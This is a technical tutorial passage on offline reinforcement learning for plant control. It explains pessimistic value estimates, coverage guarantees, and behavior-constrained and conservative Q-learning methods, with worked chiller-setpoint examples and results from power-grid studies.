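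Penalties can also be needlessly large. The simplest valid choice is proportional to $H/\sqrt{n}$, which *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes as "overly pessimistic" because it allows for the largest possible variation in outcomes. A penalty based on the observed variance is smaller where outcomes are steady, so a setpoint that always leads to nearly the same energy use needs fewer records for the same penalty than one whose results vary widely.

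No comparable formula exists for deep networks. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the only uncertainty function anyone could compute for them was a trivial one, which treats every departure from the logged actions as maximally uncertain. Practical methods therefore approximate the penalty, and they differ mostly in how they do so.

### What the guarantee covers

If the penalty meets its condition, the learned policy does nearly as well as any comparison policy whose states and actions the log covers well. Write $V^{\pi}(s_1)$ for the true expected total of a comparison policy $\pi$ from starting state $s_1$. Then

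$$V^{\pi}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h) \mid s_1\big].$$

The right-hand side is twice the sum of the penalties along the path that $\pi$ would take. Jin and colleagues state the result for the best possible policy, but their proof does not depend on the policy being the best.

The proof has two parts. First, the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error, so the learner never overestimates its own policy, whose true value is at least $\hat V_1(s_1)$. Second, along the path of the comparison policy $\pi$, each backup is too low by at most $2\Gamma_h$, with up to one $\Gamma_h$ from the estimation error and one from the penalty. The learner chose the action with the highest pessimistic value at every step, so its policy is worse than $\pi$ by at most the sum of these amounts. In the setpoint example, the chosen setpoint is therefore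 at most 1 point worse than A and at most 10 points worse than B.

The bound does not depend on how well the log covers other policies. Buckman and colleagues' bound for a learner without pessimism also includes the largest uncertainty of any policy, so a guarantee requires data on all policies, a condition called *uniform coverage*. This is consistent with the failure of the agent that learned from the hopping expert's data. With pessimism, good coverage of one good policy is enough, because poorly covered policies get low estimates and the learner won't choose one because of a chance overestimate.

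*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures this kind of coverage with a single number, $C^*$. For each state-action pair, the share of time the comparison policy spends there is divided by the pair's share of the log, and $C^*$ is the largest of these ratios. If a policy would spend 30% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the log, $C^*$ is at least 30. It equals 1 when the comparison policy produced the log. When $C^*$ is clearly above 1, the error shrinks as $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ with the number of rows $N$, so a policy with four times the $C^*$ needs four times the data for the same error. When $C^*$ is almost exactly 1, the error shrinks as $1/N$, so halving it takes twice the data instead of four times.

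Coverage concerns state-action pairs, so no single operator needs to have run the plant well all day. If one shift handled mornings well and another handled afternoons well, the guarantee can apply to a policy that combines them, provided the good mornings lead to afternoon states that appear in the log. Jin and colleagues also point out that many poor decisions in the log lower its average performance but don't weaken the bound for a good policy that avoids them. A pessimistic learner can therefore beat the behavior policy by a wide margin.

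It can do so only if the behavior policy varied its actions. If fixed rules chose every action in the log as a function of the recorded state, any other policy must in some state take an action that the rules never took there, so its $C^*$ is infinite. Only the old rules have a finite $C^*$, and the guarantee is just that the learned policy will be nearly as good as they were. This is the case for the building with the fixed 6°C setpoint. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behavior policy when $C^*$ is infinite. Assumptions about how results at one setpoint carry over to another can extend the coverage, as the linear features do, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) proves a similar result for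 much richer models of the system, provided that the true dynamics are among the models the learner considers.

The guarantee also assumes that the log came from the same system the policy will control, and that rewards and next states depend only on the recorded state and action. A chiller that has lost capacity since last summer breaks this assumption. The count for a setpoint may still be 400 and its penalty 0.5, even though the records date from before the chiller lost capacity.

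The bound is also far too loose for working out how many rows an operator needs, so the theory's practical use is to show which data matter. Suppose a plant is simplified to 100 states, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a $C^*$ of 2. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the formula that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for their algorithm gives about 80 billion rows to come within 5% of the maximum possible value. Collecting them at one row every five minutes would take 760,000 years. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least about 4 million rows, or 38 years of data, on the hardest systems of this size. Real plants are much more regular than those worst cases.

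The bound gives no useful assurance outside the log's coverage. If the comparison policy passes through state-action pairs with few or no records, the penalties on the right-hand side can add up to more than $H$, the largest possible difference in value. If the plant starts in a state unlike anything in the log, every policy passes through such pairs from the first step.

### A low estimate is not a safe action

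Pessimism changes the scores a learner uses to rank actions, and the learner then takes the top-ranked action, however low its score. If every count is zero, the count-based penalty is the same for all actions and doesn't help rank them. Pessimism doesn't provide what engineers usually mean by caution, which is keeping a reserve chiller ready, staying away from equipment limits and stopping when the readings make no sense.

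Rawat gives a small example in which an engine has low or high mileage, and the owner can keep it or replace it. The log has forty records each of keeping at low mileage, replacing at low mileage, and keeping at high mileage, but none of replacing at high mileage. Replacing the high-mileage engine is the right action, with a true value of 4.31 against 4.08 for keeping it. Conservative Q-learning estimates replacement at −2.78 and keeping at 2.00, so it keeps the engine. An ordinary method without pessimism also keeps the engine here, because it leaves the missing value at 0, but pessimism strengthens the preference for running a worn machine. In the chilled-water plant, an emergency measure such as shutting off cooling to half the building would also get a large penalty, because operators almost never do it.

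Pessimism can also leave a risky action almost unpenalized. If operators have run a pump near its limit for years without a failure, the data contain thousands of records of that habit, so its penalty is tiny. The penalty depends on how much is known about an action's average result, and it accounts for how bad the worst result could be only so far as the reward and its variance reflect it. Under the square-root rule, a setpoint that might damage a compressor gets the same penalty as one that might make an office stuffy, if their counts are equal.

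A constraint also differs from a low score because no estimated benefit can outweigh it. In the setpoint example, B would have scored higher than A if B's four records had averaged 15 instead of 12. A hard limit on the setpoint would have excluded B whatever the average.

A pessimistic algorithm returns a policy whether $C^*$ is low or high, so the operator needs a separate check to decide whether to deploy it. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating $C^*$ before training. As a rule of thumb, a pessimistic method is reasonable if $C^*$ is below about 30. If it is above 100, the operator should not deploy a new policy until more data are available.

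### The cost of passing over untried actions

One objection to pessimism is that it gives up good actions just because nobody has tried them. In the worst case for pessimism, which Xiao and colleagues describe, the log contains only bad actions. A pessimistic learner then picks one of them, while an optimistic learner, which adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, picks a good action. They also prove that pessimistic, optimistic and purely average-based rules have the same worst-case error, up to a logarithmic factor.

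Experiments also show that pessimism can limit improvement over the behavior policy. Buckman and colleagues trained several kinds of learner on logs from simplified Atari games. In Freeway, the pessimistic learner barely improved on copying the behavior policy, while a learner without pessimism was close to the best possible score when the logged actions were moderately random. Rawat simulated a retailer that sets prices for perishable stock and learns from the log of an already good pricing rule. Simple imitation earned 96.8% of the best possible return. Three pessimistic methods earned about 92%, losing some revenue by trying to improve on the rule. The one value-learning method without pessimism earned 24.7%.

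The bound partly answers the objection because it limits the loss from passing over an action to twice that action's penalty. The learner can therefore miss a large benefit only where the data are thin, and other methods can't do reliably better there. For example, two plants could have identical logs that never contain 50°F water. In one plant, 50°F would save energy, and in the other it would make the building humid. Any rule based only on the log chooses the same setpoint for both, so it either forgoes the savings in the first or makes the second humid. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear systems. For any algorithm, there is some system and log on which its expected shortfall is at least proportional to the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

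That leaves open which way to guess. Xiao and colleagues compare the rules when the log has unlimited data on $m$ of $k$ actions, chosen at random, and one record of each of the others. Pessimism has a better error bound than optimism with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

For two actions this is one half, and for five logged actions out of ten it is 99.6%. Optimism does better only if the log contains the worst actions and none of the better ones. Operators don't choose at random, but they have reasons to avoid the worst actions, which favors pessimism further. Buckman and colleagues add that in most real tasks bad policies far outnumber good ones, so a policy that looks good by mistake is probably bad.

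An operator can recover the lost benefit by collecting the missing data. Setpoint B needed 13 more records, or just over an hour of operation at one record every five minutes. In practice it would take longer, because the square-root rule assumes independent readings, and consecutive readings from one afternoon are not independent.

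## Keeping the controller close to logged actions

A *behavior constraint* limits which actions the learner can choose, so it doesn't need an exact penalty, which isn't available for deep networks. The learner still ranks actions by Q-value, but it must choose among actions similar to those in the log. Methods define similarity differently, and the definition matters most when the log contains a good action that operators rarely used.

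### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues named extrapolation error and introduced *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ) in the same paper. BCQ trains a generative model, a perturbation network and two Q-networks.

The generative model, a variational autoencoder, learns which actions are plausible in each state. Its encoder turns a logged state and action into a short list of random numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. To propose an action in a given state, the learner draws new random numbers, and the decoder turns them into an action the operator might have taken in that state. The researchers kept the draws between −0.5 and 0.5, near the center of the distribution, to limit how far the proposed actions stray from logged ones.

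The learner draws ten candidates for each state. The perturbation network then shifts each candidate by at most a fixed amount $\Phi$ to raise its Q-value. Without this step, the learner would need many more draws to find a setpoint slightly better than the logged ones.

Both Q-networks score every candidate $a_i$, and the training target combines their scores:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a_i}\Big[\,0.75 \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + 0.25 \max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\Big].$$

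The extra weight on the lower score penalizes disagreement between the two networks, which tends to be larger where data are sparse. Suppose the networks value one setpoint at −2,900 and −3,100, and another at −3,010 and −3,030. The first has the better average, but its combined score is −3,050, lower than the second's −3,025, so the backup uses the second. Fujimoto and colleagues also meant this weighting to steer the policy toward familiar states. It can steer the policy away from rare states, but not from unvisited ones, because those never appear in a backup.

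In operation, BCQ draws ten candidate actions, perturbs them, and applies the one that the first Q-network rates highest. It would imitate the operator if it drew only one candidate and did not perturb it, and it would be ordinary Q-learning if it drew unlimited candidates and could perturb them across the whole action range.

On the robot data where the standard algorithm had failed, BCQ's values stayed stable and its policy matched or beat the one that produced the data. The team also trained BCQ on 100,000 steps from an expert made to act at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while imitation and the standard algorithms did poorly. When the team allowed larger perturbations by increasing $\Phi$ on pure expert data, performance fell and the values became unstable. In another test, they dropped the generative model and trained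 a policy to choose actions to which 4 or 10 Q-networks gave similar values. The value estimates were stable, but the policy did not keep to the expert's actions.

### The guarantee and its starting state

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler version of the method, which stores a separate value for each state-action pair. Its backup takes the maximum only over actions that the log $\mathcal B$ contains for the next state:

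$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal B} Q(s',a').$$

The theorem applies to a deterministic system, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result. It also requires a *coherent* log, meaning that every next state in the log is also the starting state of some row, unless the run ended there. Any unbroken recording satisfies this, apart from its last row. Under these conditions, the method converges to the best policy that uses only logged state-action pairs. From any logged state, that policy does at least as well as the one that produced the log.

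In a coherent log, every logged action leads to a state that also has a logged action, so a policy that starts in a logged state can keep choosing logged actions indefinitely and avoid extrapolation error. If the plant starts the day at 104°F with a chiller out of service and the log has no such state, the policy has no logged actions to choose from and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

The assumption of determinism is just as important for a real plant. In a deterministic system, a controller can reach a state outside the log only by taking an untried action, so constraining its actions also constrains its states. This doesn't hold when weather affects the plant, because an ordinary setpoint can be followed by an afternoon with conditions that aren't in the log. BCQ's generative model will still propose ten setpoints for that afternoon, but it has to extrapolate to do so, just as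 a Q-network would.

### Near the distribution or within its support

A simpler constraint adds a penalty for distance from the logged action. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, limits overestimation by using the smaller of two critics' estimates. They added one term to the actor's objective, for behavior cloning (imitation of the logged actions), and called the result TD3+BC:

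$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}.$$

The first term favors actions with high Q-values, and the second pulls the policy toward what the operator did. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance between the terms steady across tasks whose rewards have different scales. Fujimoto and Gu used $\alpha = 2.5$ throughout and rescaled each sensor reading to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. TD3+BC scored 979 points in total over 15 datasets from three simulated robots, against 595 for plain imitation. Performance on some tasks began to drop at $\alpha = 1$, which gives more weight to imitation, and at $\alpha = 4$, which gives more weight to the Q-values.

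Kumar and colleagues argue that matching how often the operator took each action is too strict. If the operator acted almost at random, a policy that matches those frequencies also acts almost at random, even if the data are good enough to learn a strong policy. They propose matching only the *support*, the set of actions that the behavior policy $\pi_b$ takes with more than some small probability $\varepsilon$. The learned policy can choose freely within that set.

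They justify this with a bound on the expected gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible one. Let $\Pi$ be the set of allowed policies, and let $\bar\delta$ stand for the error made in each round of training. Then the gap is eventually at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the value lost if the constraint excludes the best policy. $C(\Pi)$ measures how much the states reached by allowed policies differ from those in the log. Loosening the constraint lowers $\alpha(\Pi)$ but raises $C(\Pi)$. If an allowed policy can reach a state that never appears in the log, $C(\Pi)$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

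BEAR approximates the support of the logged data with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a few actions from the policy with a few from the data. With only four or five samples, the statistic is too coarse to detect differences in frequency, so it mainly responds to actions outside the logged range. BEAR keeps the statistic's average below 0.05. On data from a half-trained robot controller, BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin, while BCQ often did little better than imitation. On random data, BCQ did poorly because its constraint was too strict, but BEAR still learned. However, BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs.

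### Learning without querying untried actions

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC all ask the Q-network about actions that may not be in the log, and they rely on the constraint to keep those actions close. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) removes such queries from value learning. A learner could do this by always using the operator's actual next action in the backup, but it would then learn only how good the operator is. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of the best logged action instead, using a second network $V(s)$ and two losses:

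$$\begin{aligned}
L_V &= \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \quad u = Q(s,a)-V(s),\\
L_Q &= \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal B}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first is the *expectile loss*. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so the loss multiplies squared errors by $\tau$ when $V$ is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high. At $\tau = 0.5$ both kinds of error count equally, and $V$ estimates the average value of the logged actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best logged action. The second loss is an ordinary squared error, which averages over next states so that a lucky outcome, such as a cool breeze after a bad setpoint, doesn't count as a good decision. Rawat describes $\tau = 0.7$ as a balance between exploiting the best observed actions and limiting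 the effect of noise.

IQL then extracts a policy, usually by weighted imitation, which *HOFLON* (2025), a process-control paper, also describes. The policy copies logged actions, with each one weighted by $e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\eta}$ so that better-than-usual decisions count for more. A smaller $\eta$ makes the policy more selective. This step also uses only logged actions.

### Two setpoints, several policies

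Suppose a log has 400 records of the same operating state. The operator chose 44°F in 360 of them, with an average score of 10, and 48°F in the other 40, with an average of 12. For simplicity, assume the choice has no later consequences, so these averages are the Q-values. The Q-network fits a straight line through them and predicts 14 at the 52°F limit, but rooms would become unbearably humid at that setting.

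| Method | What it does in this state |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 52°F |
| TD3+BC, $\alpha=2.5$ | 46.6°F |
| IQL with weighted imitation, $\eta=1$ | 48°F in 45% of decisions, otherwise 44°F |
| BCQ, ten candidates, no perturbation | 48°F in 65% of decisions, otherwise 44°F |
| Exact support constraint, $\varepsilon=5\%$ | 48°F |

BCQ's figure is the chance that at least one of ten draws is the rarer setpoint, $1-0.9^{10}$. For systems with a short list of possible actions, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues replace the random draws with a cutoff, which allows an action if its probability exceeds a set fraction of the most likely action's probability. Here the rarer setpoint is 0.11 times as likely as the more common one, so a cutoff of 0.1 gives 48°F every time and a cutoff of 0.2 gives 44°F.

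IQL's value estimate rises with $\tau$, from 10.2 at $\tau = 0.5$ to 10.4 at 0.7, 11 at 0.9 and 11.8 at 0.99. The table's 45% does not depend on $\tau$, because $V$ is the same for both setpoints and cancels out. That figure also assumes a policy network that can represent the two setpoints as separate choices. A network that outputs a single setpoint would learn the weighted average of the two, 45.8°F.

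TD3+BC ends up at a setpoint that nobody has tried. The average squared distance to the logged actions is smallest at their mean, 44.4°F, and the upward slope of the Q-values moves the policy 2.2 degrees above that. A temperature between two logged ones is probably harmless, but for some equipment, averaging two good actions produces a bad one.

The formula for $\lambda$ divides by the size of the Q-values, although only the difference between actions matters, so adding a constant to every reward changes how closely the policy follows the operator. If the two Q-values in the example were −2,950 and −2,900, as they might be for a plant whose reward is minus its energy use, TD3+BC would divide by a much larger number and choose 44.6°F, barely above the logged mean.

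How a method turns values into a policy can matter more than how it learns the values. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared ways of turning values into a policy on eight simulated tasks, with two ways of learning values for each. Moving the policy up the slope of the Q-values while penalizing departures from logged actions, as TD3+BC does, worked at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of the 16 settings. When used with IQL's values, this approach queries untried actions, which IQL avoids, but only in the final step of turning the values into a policy.

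Park and colleagues also found that the policies often did well in states like those in the data, and that their mistakes in new states limited performance. Fujimoto and Gu had earlier found that, with every offline method they examined, including their own, a trained policy's worst test run often fell far below its average. This did not happen with policies trained online. They suspected the cause was poor generalization to states missing from the data.

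### Reconfiguring a distribution network

A distribution network carries electricity from substations to customers. Its lines must form a tree, without loops, which operators can reshape by closing one switch and opening another. In *Batch-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Distribution Network Reconfiguration*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to make at most one such exchange per hour. They used four standard test networks with 16 to 119 buses (connection points), the largest with 3.9 quadrillion possible configurations. The reward was minus the cost of line losses, switching and voltage violations.

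Their constraint lowers the reward by $\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the behavior policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(a|s) - \log \pi_b(a|s)\big].$$

This penalty becomes very large if the policy often takes an action that the operator almost never took. In a single state, the best policy under the penalty chooses each action with probability proportional to $\pi_b(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$. For the two setpoints and $\eta=1$, that policy again chooses 48°F in 45% of decisions.

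The team had real household meter readings and solar data but no switching records, so they simulated the switching. In each log, a model-based controller whose line parameters were off by 10% made a certain share of the decisions. In the other hours, the switches changed at random one time in five and otherwise stayed as they were. The team trained the learned controllers on 52 weeks of data and tested them on the following week. The table gives their cost savings relative to the mixture of decisions that produced each log.

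| Share decided by the model-based controller | 16 buses | 33 buses | 70 buses | 119 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 32% | 34% | 23% |
| 50% | 9% | 12% | 18% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% | 3% | 0% | −2% |
| 100% | −3% | 0% | −1% | 0% |

The constraint clearly helped. On the 119-bus network with the 100% log, the constrained controller cost \$2,046 for the week, while soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without the constraint, cost \$4,449. But the savings in the upper rows are relative to logs full of random switching. On the 16-bus, 33-bus and 119-bus networks, no learned controller cost less than the model-based controller on its own (\$2,385 on the 16-bus network), whichever log it trained on. On the 70-bus network, the best learned controller cost 0.1% less. The method learned to avoid the log's bad decisions but did not noticeably improve on the good ones. There may have been little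 room for improvement if a model with 10% errors already gives nearly optimal switching.

The researchers also tested a trained controller in unfamiliar states on the 16-bus network. In one test, they put the network into configurations that its log did not contain. In another, they disconnected the solar panels and added heavy loads, which took the power flows about 1.3 times as far from their average as anything in the log. The controller's costs stayed below or close to those of the mixture of decisions in the log. This is encouraging, but the network has only 190 configurations, and the software blocked any exchange that would create a loop or cut off customers in every state, including those missing from the log.

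### Voltage control in a microgrid

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) tested BCQ on a simulated 33-bus network with solar panels. The controller sets how much reactive power each solar inverter supplies or absorbs, which raises or lowers the local voltage. The reward penalizes voltage deviations and heavy use of the inverters. The load and solar data came from Portugal and Belgium.

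They made three logs of 200,000 steps each. A well-trained agent produced the "expert" log, with an average return of −5.7 per run. The "medium" log came from the same agent with 5% noise added to its actions, and averaged −15.8. The "poor" log came from purely random actions and averaged −85.4. They then compared BCQ, which rules out untried actions, with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of those actions instead.

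Both methods did well on the expert log. On the other two, conservative Q-learning kept all voltages within 5% of the target for more of the time than BCQ did, and its average deviation was smaller. BCQ still learned usable control from random actions, but its control was worse when the log was worse. This agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found on robots. After training on random actions, BCQ's generative model produces random actions, and ten random settings of several inverters seldom include a good combination. Yang and Zhu allowed a perturbation of only 0.05, which is too small to turn a bad candidate into a good one.

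### When a rule chose every action

The last row of the savings table resembles conditions in many real plants. A model-based controller that always gives the same output for the same inputs is, in effect, a fixed rule, and no constrained controller in that row improved on the fixed rule.

If the log has only one action per state, BCQ, BEAR and IQL all return the existing rule, apart from BCQ's small perturbation and errors in fitting the networks. BCQ's ten candidates are nearly identical, and the support that BEAR tries to match contains a single action. With only one logged action in each state, IQL's $V$ equals $Q$ at any $\tau$, so every weight equals 1 and weighted imitation becomes plain imitation.

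TD3+BC can still move away from the rule, because its penalty only discourages distance. It moves toward actions to which the Q-network assigns higher values, but a log with one action per state provides no direct evidence of how value changes with the action. If the network's estimates don't depend on the action, as in the plants that Luo and colleagues studied, the policy keeps following the rule. Otherwise, it moves in a direction based on the network's extrapolation.

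Real states never repeat exactly, so the learner can depart slightly from the logged actions. If a rule sets the water to 44°F on hot days and slightly higher on cooler ones, a generative model that does not fully distinguish similar states will also propose slightly warmer water on a hot day. But the log cannot show whether this is an improvement, because the rule used warmer water only in cooler weather.

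The remedy is to have more varied actions in the log. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) found that controllers performed better when trained on logs of expert decisions with a suitable amount of randomness added. This randomness has to be added deliberately, while the plant is still running under the old rules.

### Logs from several operators

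Different operators also add variation to the logs, because they make different choices in similar states. *Expert or not?* (2025) points out that plain imitation can do badly on logs that mix expert and irrelevant behavior, while offline reinforcement learning can combine the useful parts. But most behavior constraints need an explicit or implicit estimate of the behavior policy, and a mixture of policies is harder to estimate.

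Gao, Wang and colleagues could measure the error in the estimate because they had simulated the operators. They used the total variation distance, the share of probability that an estimate assigns to the wrong actions. On the 119-bus network, the error was 1% when the model-based controller made every decision, which left the learner nothing to gain. It was 31% when the model-based controller made a tenth of the decisions, which left the learner the most to gain. The controller trained on the log with the 31% error still cost 23% less than the logged decisions, so a rough estimate can be good enough.

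An operator with a real log does not know the true distribution that the logged actions came from. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) acknowledges that a claimed improvement over the behavior policy is an improvement over an estimate of that policy.

Researchers commonly treat several operators as one, as Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues do for convenience. In a plant, this can hide a good operator. If a relief operator who works 1% of the shifts has found the best setpoint, ten draws from a perfect generative model include that setpoint only about 10% of the time. A support threshold of 5% would exclude it.

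Blending operators' behavior can also lead a controller into new states. Suppose one operator cools the building hard in the morning and coasts through the afternoon, while another cools steadily all day. A generative model that fails to distinguish their states may propose coasting on an afternoon when nobody cooled the building in the morning. Kumar and colleagues mention mixed logs as a case where constraints on actions can instead be too cautious, and suggest directly constraining the states that a policy visits. They left designing such a method to future work.

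## Conservative Q-learning

During training, conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the Q-values of actions the policy is likely to select and raises those of logged actions. The policy then selects actions by Q-value as usual. A behavior constraint, by contrast, limits the policy without changing the Q-values, so an untried action can keep an inflated value. CQL also needs no model of the operator's behavior, which helps when the logs come from several operators.

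### The plain penalty

Ordinary value learning fits each Q-value to a Bellman backup. Let $y_k(s,a)$ be the backup target for a logged pair in round $k$ of training. The derivation in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* starts by adding a term that pushes some values down:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\big[(Q(s,a)-y_k(s,a))^2\big].$$

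The penalty lowers the Q-values of actions drawn from $\mu(a|s)$, usually those the current policy favors. The second term is the ordinary squared error, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight relative to it. Both terms use states from the log $\mathcal B$, because ordinary training never evaluates the Q-network at other states.

If the learner stores a separate value for each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives the result of one update:

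$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = y_k(s,a) - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}.$$

The penalty is largest for actions that the policy takes often and the operator took rarely. In the earlier example of 400 records, the operator chose 44°F in 90% of them and 48°F in the other 10%. The average scores were 10 for 44°F and 12 for 48°F. Suppose the current policy always chooses 48°F, so $\mu$ puts all its weight there. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of 48°F falls by 0.1/0.1 = 1, to 11, and the value of 44°F stays at 10.

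Unlike a lower confidence bound, this penalty depends on an action's share of the records rather than its number of records. An action with 4 records out of 40 gets the same penalty as one with 4,000 out of 40,000, although an average from 4 records is far less certain. The same paper describes a variant that divides by the number of records instead, so the penalty shrinks toward zero as data accumulate.

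### Raising the logged actions

The plain penalty lowers values more than necessary if the learner only needs to avoid overestimating its policy as a whole. The second version therefore subtracts the average Q-value of the logged actions inside the penalty:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Minimizing this expression pushes the first average down and the second one up. The exact update becomes

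$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = y_k(s,a) - \alpha\left[\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)} - 1\right].$$

In the setpoint example, the value of 48°F now falls by only 0.9, to 11.1, and the value of 44°F rises by 0.1, to 10.1. These changes cancel when weighted by how often the operator chose each setpoint, so the penalty leaves the average value of the operator's choices unchanged and lowers the value of a policy that departs from the operator's habits.

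### The log-sum-exp version

The learner still has to choose $\mu$ in every round. CQL picks the distribution that makes the penalty as large as possible, with a bonus for spreading the weight over several actions. The solution gives each action a share proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and substituting it produces the version that most implementations train:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\big[(Q(s,a)-y_k(s,a))^2\big].$$

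The log-sum-exp term is a smooth approximation of the maximum. For values of 10 and 11 it equals 11.31, and for 10 and 20 it is almost exactly 20. Minimizing it therefore mainly lowers the value estimate of the action currently rated highest, while the next term raises the estimates for the logged actions.

Suppose the log for some state contains only the setpoint 44°F, whose Q-value and backup target are both 10, and the learner overvalues the untried setpoint 52°F at 11. The untried setpoint's softmax weight is $e^{11}/(e^{10}+e^{11})$, or 73%. With $\alpha = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, one training step lowers its Q-value by 0.073, to 10.93, and raises the logged setpoint's Q-value by the same amount, to 10.07. After ten steps with the target held fixed, both Q-values are about 10.39, and the logged setpoint ranks higher from then on.

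The squared error gradually pulls the logged value back toward 10. The untried value has no backup target, so it keeps falling, but more slowly as its share shrinks, to under 5% when it is 3 points below the logged value. In a neural network, the two values depend on the same weights, so fitting the logged actions also limits how far the untried value can fall.

The learner can compute the sum over actions exactly when there are only a few of them. For continuous actions, the researchers estimated it in each state from ten random actions and ten from the current policy. This estimate becomes noisy when each action has many parts, such as commands for a robotic hand with 24 joints. A variant that weights actions sampled from the previous policy trained more steadily on such tasks. The method added about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

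### What the theorems guarantee

The plain penalty gives a lower bound on the Q-value of every action in each logged state. With high probability, no estimate exceeds the true value if

$$\alpha \ge \max_{s,a}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s,a)}}\;\cdot\;\max_{s,a}\frac{\pi_b(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}.$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of the pair $(s,a)$, $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and $C$ depends on the noise and the chosen confidence. The first factor is the largest likely error in one backup. The second accounts for the logged action that the penalty affects least. With more records, $\alpha$ can be smaller.

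The proof assumes a table of exact values and a log that contains every action the penalty targets, so strictly speaking it covers rare actions but not untried ones. In such a table, an untried action has no squared-error term to oppose the plain penalty, so minimizing the loss pushes the action's value toward minus infinity.

The second version bounds only the policy's expected value in each logged state. Individual logged actions can come out too high, as 44°F did at 10.1. The size of the penalty on the policy in state $s$ is $\alpha$ times

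$$D(s) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s))^2}{\pi_b(a|s)},$$

which is zero only if the policy matches the operator. For a policy that always chooses 48°F, it is 9. The bound holds with high probability if, in every logged state with $n(s)$ records,

$$\alpha > \frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s)}}\cdot\frac{1}{D(s)}.$$

The required $\alpha$ grows without limit as the policy approaches the operator's behavior, because the penalty disappears while the sampling error remains. The method must also sample the actions whose values it raises as often as the operator took them. The researchers prove that with any other distribution, the method overestimates the value of some policy.

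Another theorem shows that if $\alpha$ is large enough, CQL overestimates the gap in value between logged actions and the ones it penalizes, so it takes a larger network error to make an untried action look better. The team checked this on two sets of Hopper data by comparing the best of several random actions with the logged action. Under CQL, the random action generally had a lower value, whereas under BEAR, which constrains the policy, it had a higher one. On the expert data, the difference under BEAR kept growing during training until the policy deteriorated.

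CQL also has a safe improvement guarantee. Its policy maximizes the return in a model built from the log's own transitions, minus a penalty proportional to the average of $D(s)$. With high probability, the policy's true return falls short of the operator's by at most

$$\zeta = 2\left(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{n(s)}}\sqrt{D(s)+1}\right] - G.$$

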